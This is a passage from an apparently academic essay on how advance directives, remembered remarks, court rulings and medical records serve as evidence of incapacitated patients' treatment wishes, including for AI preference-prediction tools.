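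Earp and colleagues reject the move from the second step to the third. They argue that deceiving a competent patient overrides her own choice, which takes priority over anyone's guess about her values, whereas an unconscious patient can't make a choice. They describe respect for autonomy as a matter of degree that follows the usual order of standards for surrogates, so following inferred values shows less respect than following a directive but more than relying on best interests alone. They also argue that Annoni's standard of explicit, specific, first-person consent would rule out practices that most bioethicists accept, including broad consent to research on stored tissue, repeat prescriptions, emergency treatment of unconscious people, and directives themselves, which can't specify every future situation.

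The reply deals with the placebo, but the accepted practices listed support only the claim that consent needn't be specific. Someone who gives broad consent to tissue research or signs a directive has still consented, even if not to anything specific. Emergency treatment involves no act of consent, but it is usually defended on the grounds that it benefits the patient, which has little to do with autonomy. These examples therefore don't establish that a surrogate can respect the autonomy of someone like S, who never consented to or refused anything relevant.

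Both sides rank a competent decision above a prediction and think that predictors could be worth building, so their disagreement matters less than the exchange suggests. In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, a short statement of his case, Annoni would justify predictors by other goods, such as honouring the patient's unique identity and relieving surrogates. In practice, that ranking means a program should not treat a directive as one more input that enough emails can outweigh. If the directive is valid and applies, the emails are relevant to what it means and whether the patient revoked it.

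How much authority lay people give an advance directive seems to depend on whose it is. Toomey (2024), in *Advance medical decision-making differs across first- and third-person perspectives*, asked Americans whether to follow a preference expressed with capacity or a contrary one expressed after serious cognitive decline. Participants were more inclined to follow the earlier preference when the patient was their own future self, and the later one when the patient was a friend or a stranger. People who sign a directive may therefore expect it to be followed more strictly than their families will think it should be.

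### Four steps from a signature to a preference

To use Mrs Lind's form as evidence that she would refuse the ventilator, her daughter has to assume four things:

1. Mrs Lind understood what the form was asking.
2. Its words have a reasonably clear meaning.
3. They cover the present case.
4. She still held the preference when she lost capacity, and would hold it now.

Suppose, for illustration, that each assumption has a 90 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are. The chance that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. If one fails, the form gives her daughter little evidence about whether Mrs Lind would accept or refuse the ventilator. If half of people in her position would refuse, the chance that she would refuse is 66 per cent plus half of the remaining 34 per cent, or 83 per cent. The form therefore raises the odds of refusal from even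 to about 5 to 1, a likelihood ratio of about 5. If each assumption has an 80 per cent chance instead, the ratio is about 2.4.

The first three steps matter for authority too, since nobody can obey an instruction without knowing what it means and when it applies. The fourth matters much less, because an instruction remains in force until the person withdraws it, even though evidence about a preference weakens over the years.

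### Did she understand the question?

Many directive forms include a question about *cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (CPR), the use of chest compressions and other emergency measures to restart a stopped heart. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences to Be Resuscitated*, used a national survey of 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 and over. In the survey, 65.2 per cent said they would want CPR if their heart or breathing stopped. Respondents also estimated how likely a 70-year-old is to survive to leave hospital after CPR given outside a hospital. The true figure in Switzerland is below 8 per cent. Only 9.3 per cent of respondents chose the correct band, which ran from 0 to 25 per cent, so a respondent could overestimate the chance threefold and still be counted as correct.

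After adjusting for age, health, education and other characteristics, Meier and colleagues found that people who chose the correct band were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR. The survey can't establish that the knowledge caused the refusals, because people who dislike the idea of CPR may have read more about it. The question also offered no alternative such as comfort care, so some respondents may have accepted CPR because refusing it seemed to mean abandonment. But earlier experiments also suggest that learning the chance of survival makes people less likely to want CPR. In a study of older patients by Murphy and colleagues (1994), which Meier and colleagues cite, 41 per cent wanted CPR during an acute illness before they learned the chance of survival, and 22 per cent did afterwards.

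Overestimating how often CPR works weakens a request for it as evidence much more than a refusal. Someone who wants CPR because she thinks it works 60 per cent of the time might not want it at 8 per cent, but someone who would refuse it even at 60 per cent would hardly accept it at lower odds. Recording the signer's estimate of survival would therefore help others interpret her answer, but forms that ask for a decision about CPR don't generally ask for one.

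### How much did the form supply the answer?

A person can fully understand the options and still have no settled view. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues tested this with real directives in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (2013). They randomly gave each of 132 outpatients with incurable lung and chest diseases one of three forms. One already had a cross beside comfort-oriented care, another beside extending life, and the third had no crosses. Patients could strike out the default and choose something else.

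The researchers analysed forms completed by 94 patients. On the comfort form, 77 per cent chose comfort, compared with 61 per cent on the blank form and 43 per cent on the life-extension form. The shares who declined feeding tubes were 54, 45 and 26 per cent, respectively.

Because chance decided who got which form, these figures allow a rough estimate of how many choices depended on it. Assume that a ready-made cross never drives anyone away from the option it marks. Then, of every 100 patients:

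- 43 choose comfort on either of the two marked forms
- 34 choose comfort only if the form has already marked it
- 23 don't choose comfort on either form

Of the 77 patients who chose comfort on the form that preselected it, 34 (44 per cent) would not have chosen it on the form that preselected life extension. A patient who crossed out life extension and wrote in comfort would have chosen comfort on either form. Two identical choices can therefore differ greatly in strength as evidence, and a program that reads only the final choice would miss the difference.

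The percentages are imprecise because there were so few patients. A larger trial, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), randomised 515 seriously ill patients to the same three kinds of form. Of the 264 who returned valid directives, 63.5 per cent chose comfort on the comfort form, 49.5 per cent on the blank form and 37.5 per cent on the life-extension form. By the same reasoning, about 41 per cent of the comfort choices on the comfort form depended on the default. The forms made no detectable difference to later care, including hospital admissions and place of death, so the written choices may have had little influence on what doctors did.

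Halpern and colleagues also telephoned the patients in the first trial, explained the defaults and offered them the chance to change their answers. Only two of 95 wanted to reconsider, and neither changed a treatment choice. The others may not have been able to face the subject again, or may have found either goal acceptable. Halpern and colleagues suspect that people construct many such preferences when asked for them. If so, there may have been no preference for the form to reveal. The call still strengthens the authority of these directives, because a patient who keeps her choice after hearing how the form might have influenced it has endorsed that choice.

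### What do the words mean?

Mrs Lind's form refers to a "reasonable hope of recovery". She has a good chance of recovering from pneumonia but almost none of recovering from the stroke. One careful doctor could read the form as refusing the ventilator and another as allowing it.

In *Adherence to Advance Directives in Critical Care Decision Making*, Thompson, Barbour and Schwartz (2003) gave health professionals the same written case and advance directive and found that their interpretations varied widely. They attributed some of the variation to ambiguous terms and some to the professionals' own judgments about quality of life. If readers interpret a directive partly through their own values, a prediction based on it will partly reflect those values rather than the patient's. A language model that resolves the ambiguity using its training data has the same problem, though its interpretations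 may be more consistent.

A patient's family might make better predictions from a directive because they know the patient well. *Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto, 2001) tested this with 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had chosen, mostly spouses and children. Every surrogate predicted the patient's wishes about four life-sustaining treatments in nine illness scenarios. A control group made these predictions without a directive. Surrogates in the other four groups first read a directive the patient had completed, organised either by medical scenarios or by values, and half of them also discussed it with the patient.

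None of the four interventions significantly improved accuracy for any treatment or in any scenario. Discussion made some surrogates feel they understood the patient better, which is slightly worrying because their predictions had not improved.

Directives may still contain useful information, even if family members already know it. A wife of forty years, for example, may already know most of what is on the form. A companion study by Coppola, Ditto and colleagues (2001) supports this explanation. Directives did not help family members or the patients' regular doctors predict the patients' preferences, but a scenario-based directive did help hospital doctors who had never met the patients, at least in some scenarios. A program with no other information about Mrs Lind is in much the same position as those hospital doctors. Her directive could make its predictions much more accurate, but her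 daughter would learn almost nothing from them.

### Do they cover the present case?

A clear directive may not cover the situation the patient is in. *Do Advance Directives Provide Instructions That Direct Care?* (Teno et al., 1997) examined 688 directives from 569 seriously ill patients in a large American hospital study. Most only named a surrogate or used the standard wording of a living will. Ninety added instructions, and 36 of those dealt with life-sustaining treatment. Only 22, about 3 per cent of all the directives, called for withholding such treatment in the patient's situation at the time. Forms have changed since the 1990s, but nobody can list every combination of illness, treatment and prognosis.

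A directive may be good evidence about a treatment or condition it doesn't mention. If Mrs Lind had refused antibiotics for pneumonia after a severe stroke, her daughter could be fairly sure that she would also refuse a ventilator, which is more burdensome and serves the same purpose. The reverse inference is much weaker. If she had refused permanent ventilation, she might still accept ten days of it, because she may have objected only to the permanence. Similarly, someone who refuses CPR in the event of mild dementia would probably refuse it in severe dementia too, but a refusal for severe dementia is weak evidence about mild dementia.

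These inferences can fail for particular people. Someone might refuse antibiotics because of a past allergic reaction, and that refusal would have no bearing on ventilators. A written reason from the signer would help, even if it were only a sentence long.

### Did the preference last?

Even if Mrs Lind understood the form and meant it to apply to a case like this one, that was six years ago, and her preferences may have changed. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that had asked people about their treatment preferences more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with enough data to measure stability, more than 70 per cent of preferences stayed the same. Preferences were more stable among hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients than among older people without a serious illness. They were also more stable among people who had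 taken part in advance care planning. Preferences for refusing treatment were generally more stable than preferences for receiving it. The studies that looked at changes in health found no consistent link with changes in preference.

Auriemma and colleagues did not combine the results into one figure because the studies differed too much in their questions, follow-up times and definitions of stability. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, a newer review, counts a preference as unstable if it changed at least once during a study. By that definition, a patient interviewed ten times has more chances to be counted as unstable than one interviewed twice, and someone who wavers but returns to her first answer is also unstable. For a directive to be accurate when it is used, the patient's preference only has to be the same on the day of the decision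 as on the day she signed.

Broad aims may look more stable than they are. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed 82 frail older people for 24 weeks and asked them up to three times how important six aims were to them. Ratings of extending life were consistent throughout for 61 per cent of participants, and ratings of being comfortable for 86 per cent. But more than 80 per cent rated comfort as important each time, while at most 43 per cent rated extending life as important. When nearly everybody gives the same rating, most people will repeat theirs by chance. If people had answered at random in those proportions, about 29 per cent would still have been consistent about extending life and about 65 per cent about comfort. Both results are clearly better than chance, but comfort's popularity explains part of the gap between them. Unfortunately, the less stable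 aim is the one that bears more directly on life-sustaining treatment.

Mrs Lind may have changed her mind without realising it, so her daughter cannot be sure that an unchanged form reflects her latest wishes. In *False Memories for End-of-Life Decisions*, Sharman, Garry and colleagues (2008) asked older adults which life-sustaining treatments they would want, asked again about a year later, and then asked what they had said the first time. When a decision had changed, participants wrongly remembered having held their current view all along in about 75 per cent of cases, and their surrogates made the corresponding mistake in about 86 per cent.

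People who don't notice that they have changed their minds have no reason to rewrite a directive. Suppose that a quarter of those who change their minds notice it, that half of these revise the form (the half is an invented figure), and that nobody else does. Then 87.5 per cent of people who changed their minds leave the form unaltered, compared with 100 per cent of those who didn't. An unaltered form is therefore only about 1.14 times as likely if the person's preferences have persisted as if they have changed, which is close to no evidence. Rereading and re-signing the form every year would be much better evidence, because the signer would see her earlier answer each time.

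*Exploring older people’s end-of-life care preferences over time*, a scoping review, reports that participants in this research were mostly white older adults living at home in North America or Europe. It is much less certain how long preferences last among other people, including younger adults like S.

### Forecasting life with a disability

Some directives depend on a person's forecast of how they would feel. For example, a man of 60 may refuse ventilation if he is ever paralysed from the neck down, because he expects to be miserable. People with serious disabilities often report a better quality of life than he expects. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities for *The Disability Paradox*, and just over half of those with moderate to serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent.

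Bruno and colleagues (2011) surveyed members of a French association for people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed and usually communicate with their eyes. Of 65 people who rated their well-being, 47 said they were happy, and people who had lived with the condition for longer were more likely to say so. The sample probably overrepresents contented people, since only about half of those invited responded and people who had died after refusing life-sustaining treatment could not be included. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the common assumption that such a life must be unbearable.

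People adjust their activities, expectations and attention to new circumstances, a process psychologists call *adaptation*. Healthy people tend not to foresee this. In *Disability and Sunshine*, Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2005) found that healthy people predicted a better quality of life with paraplegia after an exercise that made them think about how emotions change over time. So part of the error seems correctable before a person signs a directive.

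People disagree about whether to follow the healthy signer's view or the one he would come to hold. The later view would draw on experience of living with paralysis, which the signer lacks. Some philosophers object that it may be an *adaptive preference*, Jon Elster's term in *Sour Grapes* (1983) for a preference people form by coming to want only what they can have. A prisoner's contentment with his cell, for example, is weak evidence that the cell is good for him. Elizabeth Barnes replied in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) that applying this idea to disabled people is circular, because critics dismiss their satisfaction as mere adjustment only after deciding that disability makes life worse.

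Barnes seems right that satisfaction with a disability needs no special justification. A surrogate can agree and still follow the directive, because the man may have cared about more than how he would feel. In the French survey, most of the group were happy and only 7 per cent wanted euthanasia, but 58 per cent said they would not want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Evidence that someone would probably be content therefore does not by itself show that he would accept treatment.

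As with Margo, much depends on the signer's reasons. The research on adaptation weakens a refusal based on expected misery, but has little bearing on one from a signer who wouldn't want that life even if he got used to it. The research is less useful in Margo's case, because studies of paralysed people who have kept their capacity can't show how people adapt to dementia.

### Collecting better evidence in advance

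Several of the planning tools that Funer and Hempeler favour would help with particular steps in the inference. Structured forms that flag contradictions could reduce ambiguity. The DiAD app simulates future states of health and has users state what they would want in each, which could improve understanding and coverage. Hospital record systems can prompt clinicians to discuss preferences again after a new diagnosis, when an old preference may no longer hold. A language model could explain a ventilator in simpler terms and answer follow-up questions.

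The evidence for existing tools is encouraging but limited. Funer and Hempeler cite a review in which web-based planning programs improved users' knowledge and communication and led more of them to document their wishes. Another review found American planning apps "limited in both quality and scope". Gains in knowledge and documentation don't show whether the resulting directives match what people would choose later.

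They also see a use for the predictor while a person still has capacity. A P4 could draft her likely preferences, and she could accept, change or reject the draft. When she signs the corrected version, it becomes her decision, which answers Annoni's objection for that patient. A simpler tool, the "resuscitation decision algorithm", would show her what share of people like her would choose CPR if the chance of surviving to leave hospital were over 30 per cent. That condition is easy to overlook. For the Swiss 70-year-old whose heart stops outside a hospital, the chance is under 8 per cent, so the reported share would not apply.

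A directive drafted by software also acts as a default. In trials by Halpern and colleagues, patients often kept an option that had been randomly preselected on the form, and a draft presented as based on a woman's own emails may be harder to reject. Funer and Hempeler warn that such tools could nudge users towards certain choices, oversimplify trade-offs or present invented information as fact. If the user signs a wrong draft, a later test that compares the software's prediction with her directive would count the wrong prediction as correct.

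Developers could measure this effect before offering drafts to patients. They could ask volunteers to record their preferences on a blank form, then some weeks later randomly give each of them an accurate draft, a draft with some answers reversed, or another blank form. They could then estimate the draft's influence by comparing the share of reversed answers left uncorrected with the share of answers that change between two blank forms. Afterwards, they would have to tell the volunteers about the reversed answers and keep all the test forms out of their medical records.

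Tools like these could also keep a fuller record than a paper form. The most useful additions would be the person's first answer before seeing any draft, what she believed about her chances, her reasons in her own words, and the date of each review. If she struck out a suggested answer and wrote a different one, the record should show both.

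## Remembered conversations and the courts' standards of proof

S signed nothing, so her family has to rely on what they remember her saying. Her husband's memory of "never let them do that to me" is testimony, given after her collapse about something she said before it, but the earlier calculation treated it as if it were a recording. Judges have weighed such testimony in cases about tube feeding, and their published decisions show what they found persuasive and what they didn't.

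### From a remark to a report of a remark

When a daughter tells a doctor "she always said no machines", the doctor needs to ask four things:

1. Did the mother say it, in roughly those words?
2. Did she mean it as a wish about her own treatment, or was she upset, joking or comforting somebody?
3. Does it apply to her present illness and to the treatment on offer?
4. Does the daughter have a stake in the answer, or is she reading her own wishes into her mother?

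A recording would show what the mother said, regardless of what the daughter wants, but not whether the mother meant it or whether she counted a feeding tube among the "machines".

Doubts about the witness can greatly weaken the evidence. In the invented figures for S, 40 per cent of refusers and 10 per cent of accepters had made such a remark, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose that a husband who heard the remark reports it 90 per cent of the time, and that a husband who never heard it honestly but mistakenly reports one 10 per cent of the time. Among refusers, 42 per cent of husbands report a remark (36 real, 6 imagined). Among accepters, 18 per cent do (9 real, 9 imagined). The likelihood ratio for the husband's report is therefore 42 ÷ 18, or about 2.3, down from 4 for the remark itself.

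The rate of false reports may be higher than 10 per cent. In the memory experiment by Sharman, Garry and colleagues, surrogates usually failed to notice that a relative's decision had changed. Families also tend to search their memories after the accident, when they already know which remarks would matter.

### Projection

Psychologists call it *projection* when someone attributes their own preference to another person. Fagerlin, Ditto and colleagues (2001) tested for it in two studies, reported in *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments*. In one, 60 college students predicted what a parent would want in hypothetical illnesses. In the other, the chosen surrogates of 361 older outpatients predicted what the patients would want. The students and surrogates also said what they would want for themselves in the same scenarios. Their predictions were closer to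 their own wishes than to those of the person they were predicting for, and most of their errors were in the direction of their own preferences.

Projection can give the right answer, because relatives often agree. Surrogates in these studies were right more often when they attributed their own preference to the patient than when they predicted the opposite. If a husband and wife have a 70 per cent chance of agreeing about tube feeding, a husband who knows nothing about his wife's views and answers for himself has a 70 per cent chance of being right. Surrogates in general are about that accurate, so their overall accuracy doesn't show that they know much about the particular patient.

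A doctor can check for projection by asking the surrogate, separately, what she would want for herself. If she would want a feeding tube but remembers her sister rejecting the idea, her report is more convincing than if it matched her own wish.

### Mary O'Connor

Mary O'Connor was a 77-year-old widow whom several strokes had left severely impaired but conscious. In June 1988 she lost the ability to swallow, and her hospital asked a court for permission to feed her through a tube in her nose. Her two daughters, both practical nurses, objected. The New York Court of Appeals set out the evidence in *In re Westchester County Medical Center* (1988):

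- After her husband went into hospital with cancer in 1967, she told her daughter Helen that she wouldn't want to live if she could not take care of herself and make her own decisions.
- Between 1969 and 1973 she told a colleague that she would never want to be a burden or lose her dignity, and that it was "monstrous" to use machinery to keep people alive when they were "not going to get better".
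- After her own hospital stay for heart failure in 1984, she told Helen that she would never want any sort of life support.

All three witnesses, the colleague and the two daughters, agreed she had never mentioned feeding tubes. The daughters also admitted they didn't know what she would choose if refusing meant a painful death. These admissions make the witnesses more believable, since a dishonest witness would have invented a remark about tubes, but they also show how much her remarks left open.

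Two lower courts sided with the daughters. The Court of Appeals reversed them five to two and allowed the tube. Chief Judge Wachtler held that a family needs "clear and convincing" evidence, the most demanding standard in civil cases, that the patient had "a firm and settled commitment" to ending life support in circumstances like hers. He accepted that O'Connor had made the remarks. But he wrote that many people say such things after watching someone die badly, and that older people "almost invariably" say they don't want to be a burden. He reasoned that if courts took these sentiments as proof, few nursing home patients would ever receive life-sustaining treatment.

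Wachtler's point concerns the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is how often people who would accept treatment make the same remark. If 95 per cent of people who would refuse treatment and 90 per cent of those who would accept it say they don't want to be a burden (both figures are invented), the ratio is about 1.06, so the remark barely distinguishes the two groups. Repeating it for twenty years adds little evidence, because people who say it once tend to say it again.

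In dissent, Simons replied that these were the long-held views of a woman who had worked in a hospital for twenty years and had cared for dying relatives. She made her clearest statement after her own illness, not after someone else's death. He seems right about that statement, since a person with her experience who would accept life support is much less likely to say she would refuse all of it than to say she doesn't want to be a burden. Neither judge had any figures, though. Researchers could get some by asking older people which treatments they would accept, and separately asking their relatives which remarks they remember. Comparing the answers would give a ratio for reported remarks that already reflects the relatives' faulty memory and projection.

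The judges also disagreed about whether the remarks applied. Wachtler said that a patient need not name a precise condition and treatment, but he noted that most of O'Connor's remarks concerned people dying of cancer, and she was not terminally ill. Simons asked how closely a remark would have to match the patient's circumstances, and whether a patient would have to distinguish a tube through the nose from one through the abdomen. O'Connor's own doctor had not yet chosen between the two. The same general words would be no more specific if written in a living will.

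Judge Hancock agreed with the result but thought the rule was impossible to satisfy. He argued that no court can find out what an incompetent patient wants at the moment of decision, because she may have changed her mind.

New York judges sometimes found evidence that met the standard. They had done so for Brother Fox, who had carefully discussed a case almost identical to his own. In *Delio v. Westchester County Medical Center*, the trial judge found clear and convincing evidence that Daniel Delio had rejected artificial life support for himself if he were ever in a chronic vegetative state with no hope of recovery.

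### Nancy Cruzan

Nancy Cruzan's car overturned in Missouri in January 1983, and lack of oxygen left her in a persistent vegetative state. Her parents asked the hospital to stop tube feeding. Their main evidence was a "somewhat serious conversation" that Nancy, then 25, had with a housemate about a year before the accident. She said that if sick or injured she would not want to go on unless she could live "at least halfway normally". She had also said that she wouldn't want to live as a "vegetable". The trial judge thought these remarks suggested that she would refuse the feeding. The Missouri Supreme Court called them unreliable and reversed his decision.

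In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Missouri's decision by five votes to four. The Court held that the Constitution allows a state to demand clear and convincing evidence, but it did not require every state to do so. It found only that the Missouri judges had not violated the Constitution by rejecting remarks that mentioned neither medical treatment nor feeding, and it did not decide for itself what Nancy wanted.

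Several of the majority's reasons concern the witnesses. Some relatives won't protect a patient, and a hearing may have nobody arguing the other side. Even loving relatives, the majority wrote, are "not entirely disinterested", because they may not want to watch the patient go on living a life they regard as hopeless. The justices did not doubt that Nancy's parents were loving and caring, so the concern applies to sincere witnesses as well as dishonest ones.

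In a footnote, the majority called the evidence in O'Connor's case "arguably stronger" than Cruzan's. It was stronger in that O'Connor had repeated her wishes more often and more witnesses reported them, but Cruzan's remark fits her own condition better. People could reasonably disagree about whether O'Connor's life met her standards, but hardly anyone would say that a person in a vegetative state is living halfway normally.

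Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who voted with the majority, cited a 1988 survey in which 56 per cent of people had told relatives what they would want in an irreversible coma, while 15 per cent had completed a living will. A court that accepted only documents would ignore most of the wishes people have expressed. She suggested that states should also respect a patient's choice of surrogate.

### Robert Wendland

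In September 1993 Robert Wendland crashed his truck while driving drunk. After months in a coma he regained consciousness with severe brain damage. On his best days he could catch a ball or pick out a coloured block, but he couldn't speak and depended on a feeding tube. His wife Rose eventually refused permission to replace the tube, and his mother and sister went to court to stop her.

The family remembered two conversations. During the first, when Rose's father was dying on a respirator, Robert said that he "would never want to live like that". Under cross-examination, Rose acknowledged that he had been talking about living "like a vegetable" or in a coma. The other took place after a drinking bout, when his brother Michael warned him that he would end up in a terrible accident. Three people described Robert's answer:

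- Rose remembered "Just let me go. Leave me alone."
- Michael remembered "Don't let them do that to me."
- His daughter Katie remembered him saying that he would not want to live if he couldn't provide for his family, enjoy the outdoors, feed himself, talk or communicate.

Only Katie's version closely describes his later condition. She may have listened more carefully than the others, or later events may have altered her memory. The trial judge summarised the evidence from both conversations as a wish not to live like a "vegetable", omitting the detail she remembered, and found the evidence insufficient.

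Werdegar (2001), writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Conservatorship of Wendland*, agreed and required clear and convincing evidence that withdrawing life-sustaining treatment would follow Robert's wishes or serve his best interests. The rule applied only when a court-appointed conservator wanted to withdraw such treatment from a conscious patient who had left no formal instructions and had not chosen a surrogate. Werdegar reasoned that people generally appoint someone they trust to know their wishes, whereas a court may appoint a conservator who knows much less.

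She also found it hard to ignore an exchange in which Robert's doctor questioned him using a board marked "yes" and "no". Robert answered several questions plausibly but gave no answer to "Do you want to die?" The doctor thought he probably understood some of the questions but not all. If Robert didn't understand this one, he would have stayed silent whatever he wanted, so his silence is weak evidence. It also bears more directly on what he wanted at the time than on what he had wanted before the crash.

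Judges often combine the question of what a person must have said with the question of how sure the court must be that they said it. Werdegar describes a Wisconsin case, *Edna M.F.* (1997), that separates the two. The court required a clear statement of Edna's wish to refuse treatment, but her family had to prove only that she had probably made one. Before developing Alzheimer's disease, Edna had said that she "would rather die of cancer than lose [her] mind". Even a recording of this remark would not have met the requirement for a clear statement, because she had said nothing about withdrawing treatment.

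### Paul Briggs and the Mental Capacity Act

In England, section 4(6) of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets out how the patient's own outlook counts towards best interests. So far as anyone can reasonably find out, the decision-maker must consider:

- the person's past and present wishes and feelings, especially any relevant written statement made with capacity
- the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence their decision if they had capacity
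- the other factors they would be likely to consider if they could

The Act doesn't rank these factors or specify how much evidence is enough. Under the Act, a valid advance refusal is binding, but the wishes of a patient without one can still count heavily.

Paul Briggs, a police officer, suffered severe brain damage in a motorcycle accident in July 2015. He was in a minimally conscious state, with slight and inconsistent signs of awareness. His doctors wanted to give him six months of rehabilitation. The best outcome they thought realistically possible was that he would be happy and able to choose between a red and a blue T-shirt, but would never make complex decisions again and would need care around the clock. His wife Lindsey asked the Court of Protection, which decides such cases, to let his tube feeding end.

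*Briggs v The Walton Centre NHS Trust & Another* (Charles, 2016) describes what Paul's family remembered. When his mother-in-law was dying of cancer and refused a feeding tube, he supported her and told Lindsey he would never want one. He also said he wouldn't want to live like several severely injured or paralysed people in the news. A few months before the accident, he and his sister-in-law watched a television programme about a man on life support, and he said he would want the machine turned off. She replied that she would want to see what doctors could do, but he was adamant.

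None of these remarks concerned a minimally conscious state or the scenario the doctors described. Charles first established Paul's attitudes from his remarks, his army and police experience, his closeness to his family and his taste for risk, then asked what a man with those attitudes would decide about the present situation. He concluded that Paul would be horrified by a life in which he couldn't take an active part in his family, and declined on Paul's behalf to consent to further tube feeding. *PC Paul Briggs’ wife wins declaration* (39 Essex Chambers, 2016) described this as the first such decision in England and Wales for an otherwise clinically stable patient.

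Charles deliberately set no general level of certainty, but he required a "compelling and cogent case" and said he was sure, with no reasonable doubt. He therefore claimed more certainty than the Californian judges demanded, although the remarks he relied on were hardly more specific than O'Connor's. He differed from the American judges mainly in what had to be proved. They looked for a settled decision that the patient had already made about circumstances like these, which is close to a prior preference, whereas he looked for the counterfactual preference and let Paul's character help to establish it.

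His approach uses more of the evidence, but his certainty is hard to justify. He assumed that Paul would be happy, yet the family remembered no remark about a contented life with brain damage. The relatives' accounts also weren't independent. They agreed that Lindsey knew Paul best, and she told the judge that she and Paul had a very similar stance. That may have been true, but a person projecting her own views onto him would explain her confidence the same way. Still, the relatives had known Paul for years, and none reported a remark to the contrary.

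Charles also criticised the government lawyers representing Paul for using small differences between the relatives' accounts to weaken their evidence. He wrote that complete consistency would have worried him more. This is sensible, because honest witnesses who agree on the substance usually differ in the details, and word-for-word agreement may be a sign of rehearsal.

### Why ask for more than a balance of probabilities?

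In an ordinary civil case, the claimant wins if the claim is more likely true than not. *Matter of Guttmacher (J.W.)*, from the New York Courts, explains clear and convincing evidence as evidence that makes a claim "highly probable", though the standard has no official percentage.

The main argument for the higher standard is that wrongly stopping treatment cannot be undone. The majority in *Cruzan* reasoned that the patient dies if treatment is wrongly stopped, whereas new evidence or a medical advance may still correct a mistaken decision to continue it. Wachtler said that any error should be "on the side of life".

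But keeping someone alive against her wishes is also a serious error, and a strict standard can make it common. Among the 1,000 people like S in the earlier table, a judge who requires a 90 per cent probability will stop treatment only for those who made the remark, assuming that families report every remark accurately.

| | Would refuse | Would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Remark made, so treatment stops | 300 | 25 |
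| No remark, so treatment continues | 450 | 225 |

To protect 225 people who would want treatment, the judge also continues it for 450 who would not. If the judge required only a probability of refusal above 50 per cent, treatment would stop for everyone, because even people who made no remark have a 67 per cent chance of refusing. Whether avoiding one death justifies continuing unwanted treatment for two people is a moral judgment, and the same judgment must set the threshold for acting on any prediction.

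No American judge in these cases would stop treatment on survey figures alone. In a case that Werdegar quotes, New Jersey judges said the question is what "the particular patient" would have done, not what an average person would choose. This standard protects people with unusual views, but it also means that a patient who never discussed the subject gets treatment by default, even if most people like her would refuse it.

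This default probably affects some groups more than others. In *Wendland*, an outside party argued that a high standard would defeat the wishes of young people, who seldom plan for incapacity, and poor people, who are less likely to have formal documents drawn up. Werdegar replied that California already let patients give specific oral instructions, or name a surrogate by telling their doctor. Those options help people who see a doctor and know to raise the subject, but they would have done little for S, who at 26 had no obvious reason to do so.

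### What survives in a transcript

Suppose S's family type their memories into a program that predicts her choice. The features that judges valued would survive to different degrees.

**Specificity** is well preserved if the program receives the speaker's exact words, but relatives usually remember the gist. In *Wendland*, three people described the same conversation, and the most specific account came from one of them. A program should record whether a witness is quoting or paraphrasing, and should not prefer the most detailed version just because it is easier to apply.

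A transcript mostly loses the **solemnity** of a remark. The words "Just let me go" alone don't show whether the speaker was expressing a considered wish or passing discomfort. Wachtler looked at how seriously the patient spoke and at the surrounding circumstances, so a transcript needs to describe the occasion, who was present, what prompted the remark and how others replied. Paul Briggs kept to his view after his sister-in-law disagreed, which makes his remark much stronger evidence than a nod of agreement at something on television.

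A program can use repetition as evidence only if it can tell separate occasions apart. Mary O'Connor spoke about life support over about seventeen years, whereas Robert Wendland's family gave three accounts of one evening. A program that only counted statements could treat those three accounts as three expressions of the same wish.

A program can assess **closeness in time** if someone recorded the date of the conversation. Text messages are dated automatically, but a witness may remember only that a conversation happened "after Dad died". If the witness's account includes that detail, the program can use the date of the father's death to narrow down when the conversation took place.

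A transcript also omits the witness's manner. In *Briggs*, Charles wrote that it was hard to convey the force of the family's evidence to anyone who had not heard it. This loss may matter less than he supposed, because a sincere witness can still misremember or project. Losing cross-examination is more serious. Rose Wendland's first account made her husband's remark sound as if it might cover his condition, but a question from the other side showed that he had been talking about a coma.

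An interviewer could ask such questions before the family's memories reach the program. She would speak to each witness alone, ask for remarks both for and against treatment, and ask when the witness first told anyone about them. She would record those answers before asking what the witness would want for herself.

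## Medical records, messages and past choices as evidence

An interviewer can ask S's husband what his wife was talking about when she made her remark, but someone reading a hospital note or an old text message has only the text. To judge how strongly it supports a prediction, the reader has to know who wrote it, why, and what they would have written if the patient had wanted something else.

### What a resuscitation order records

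In American hospitals, a patient's *code status* records what staff should do if her heart stops. "Full code" means they should attempt CPR, and a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order means they shouldn't. Full code is the default, so a patient can have that status even if no one has asked her about it.

*Assessment of Discordance Between Surrogate Care Goals and Medical Treatment* compared the care of seriously ill older adults with the goals their surrogates chose for them. Almost half the patients had at least one treatment or code status order that conflicted with the surrogate's goal. The most common conflict was a full code order for a patient whose surrogate wanted comfort care or something between comfort and life extension. Ten patients received CPR although their surrogates had not chosen life-sustaining treatment as the goal.

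*More than one in three proxies do not know* reports figures from a Maryland intensive care unit that allow a rough likelihood ratio. Of 48 patients whose relatives said they would want both life-support machines and CPR, 46 (96 per cent) were full code. Of eight whose relatives said they would want the machines but not CPR, six (75 per cent) were full code. As evidence that a patient would refuse CPR, a full code therefore has a ratio of 75 ÷ 96, or about 0.8, which is almost no evidence either way. A DNR order has a ratio of 25 ÷ 4, or about 6. Both ratios are imprecise, because one group has only eight people and the relatives may have been wrong. But a DNR order would be stronger evidence than a full code if full code is the default, because somebody has to act to enter a DNR order.

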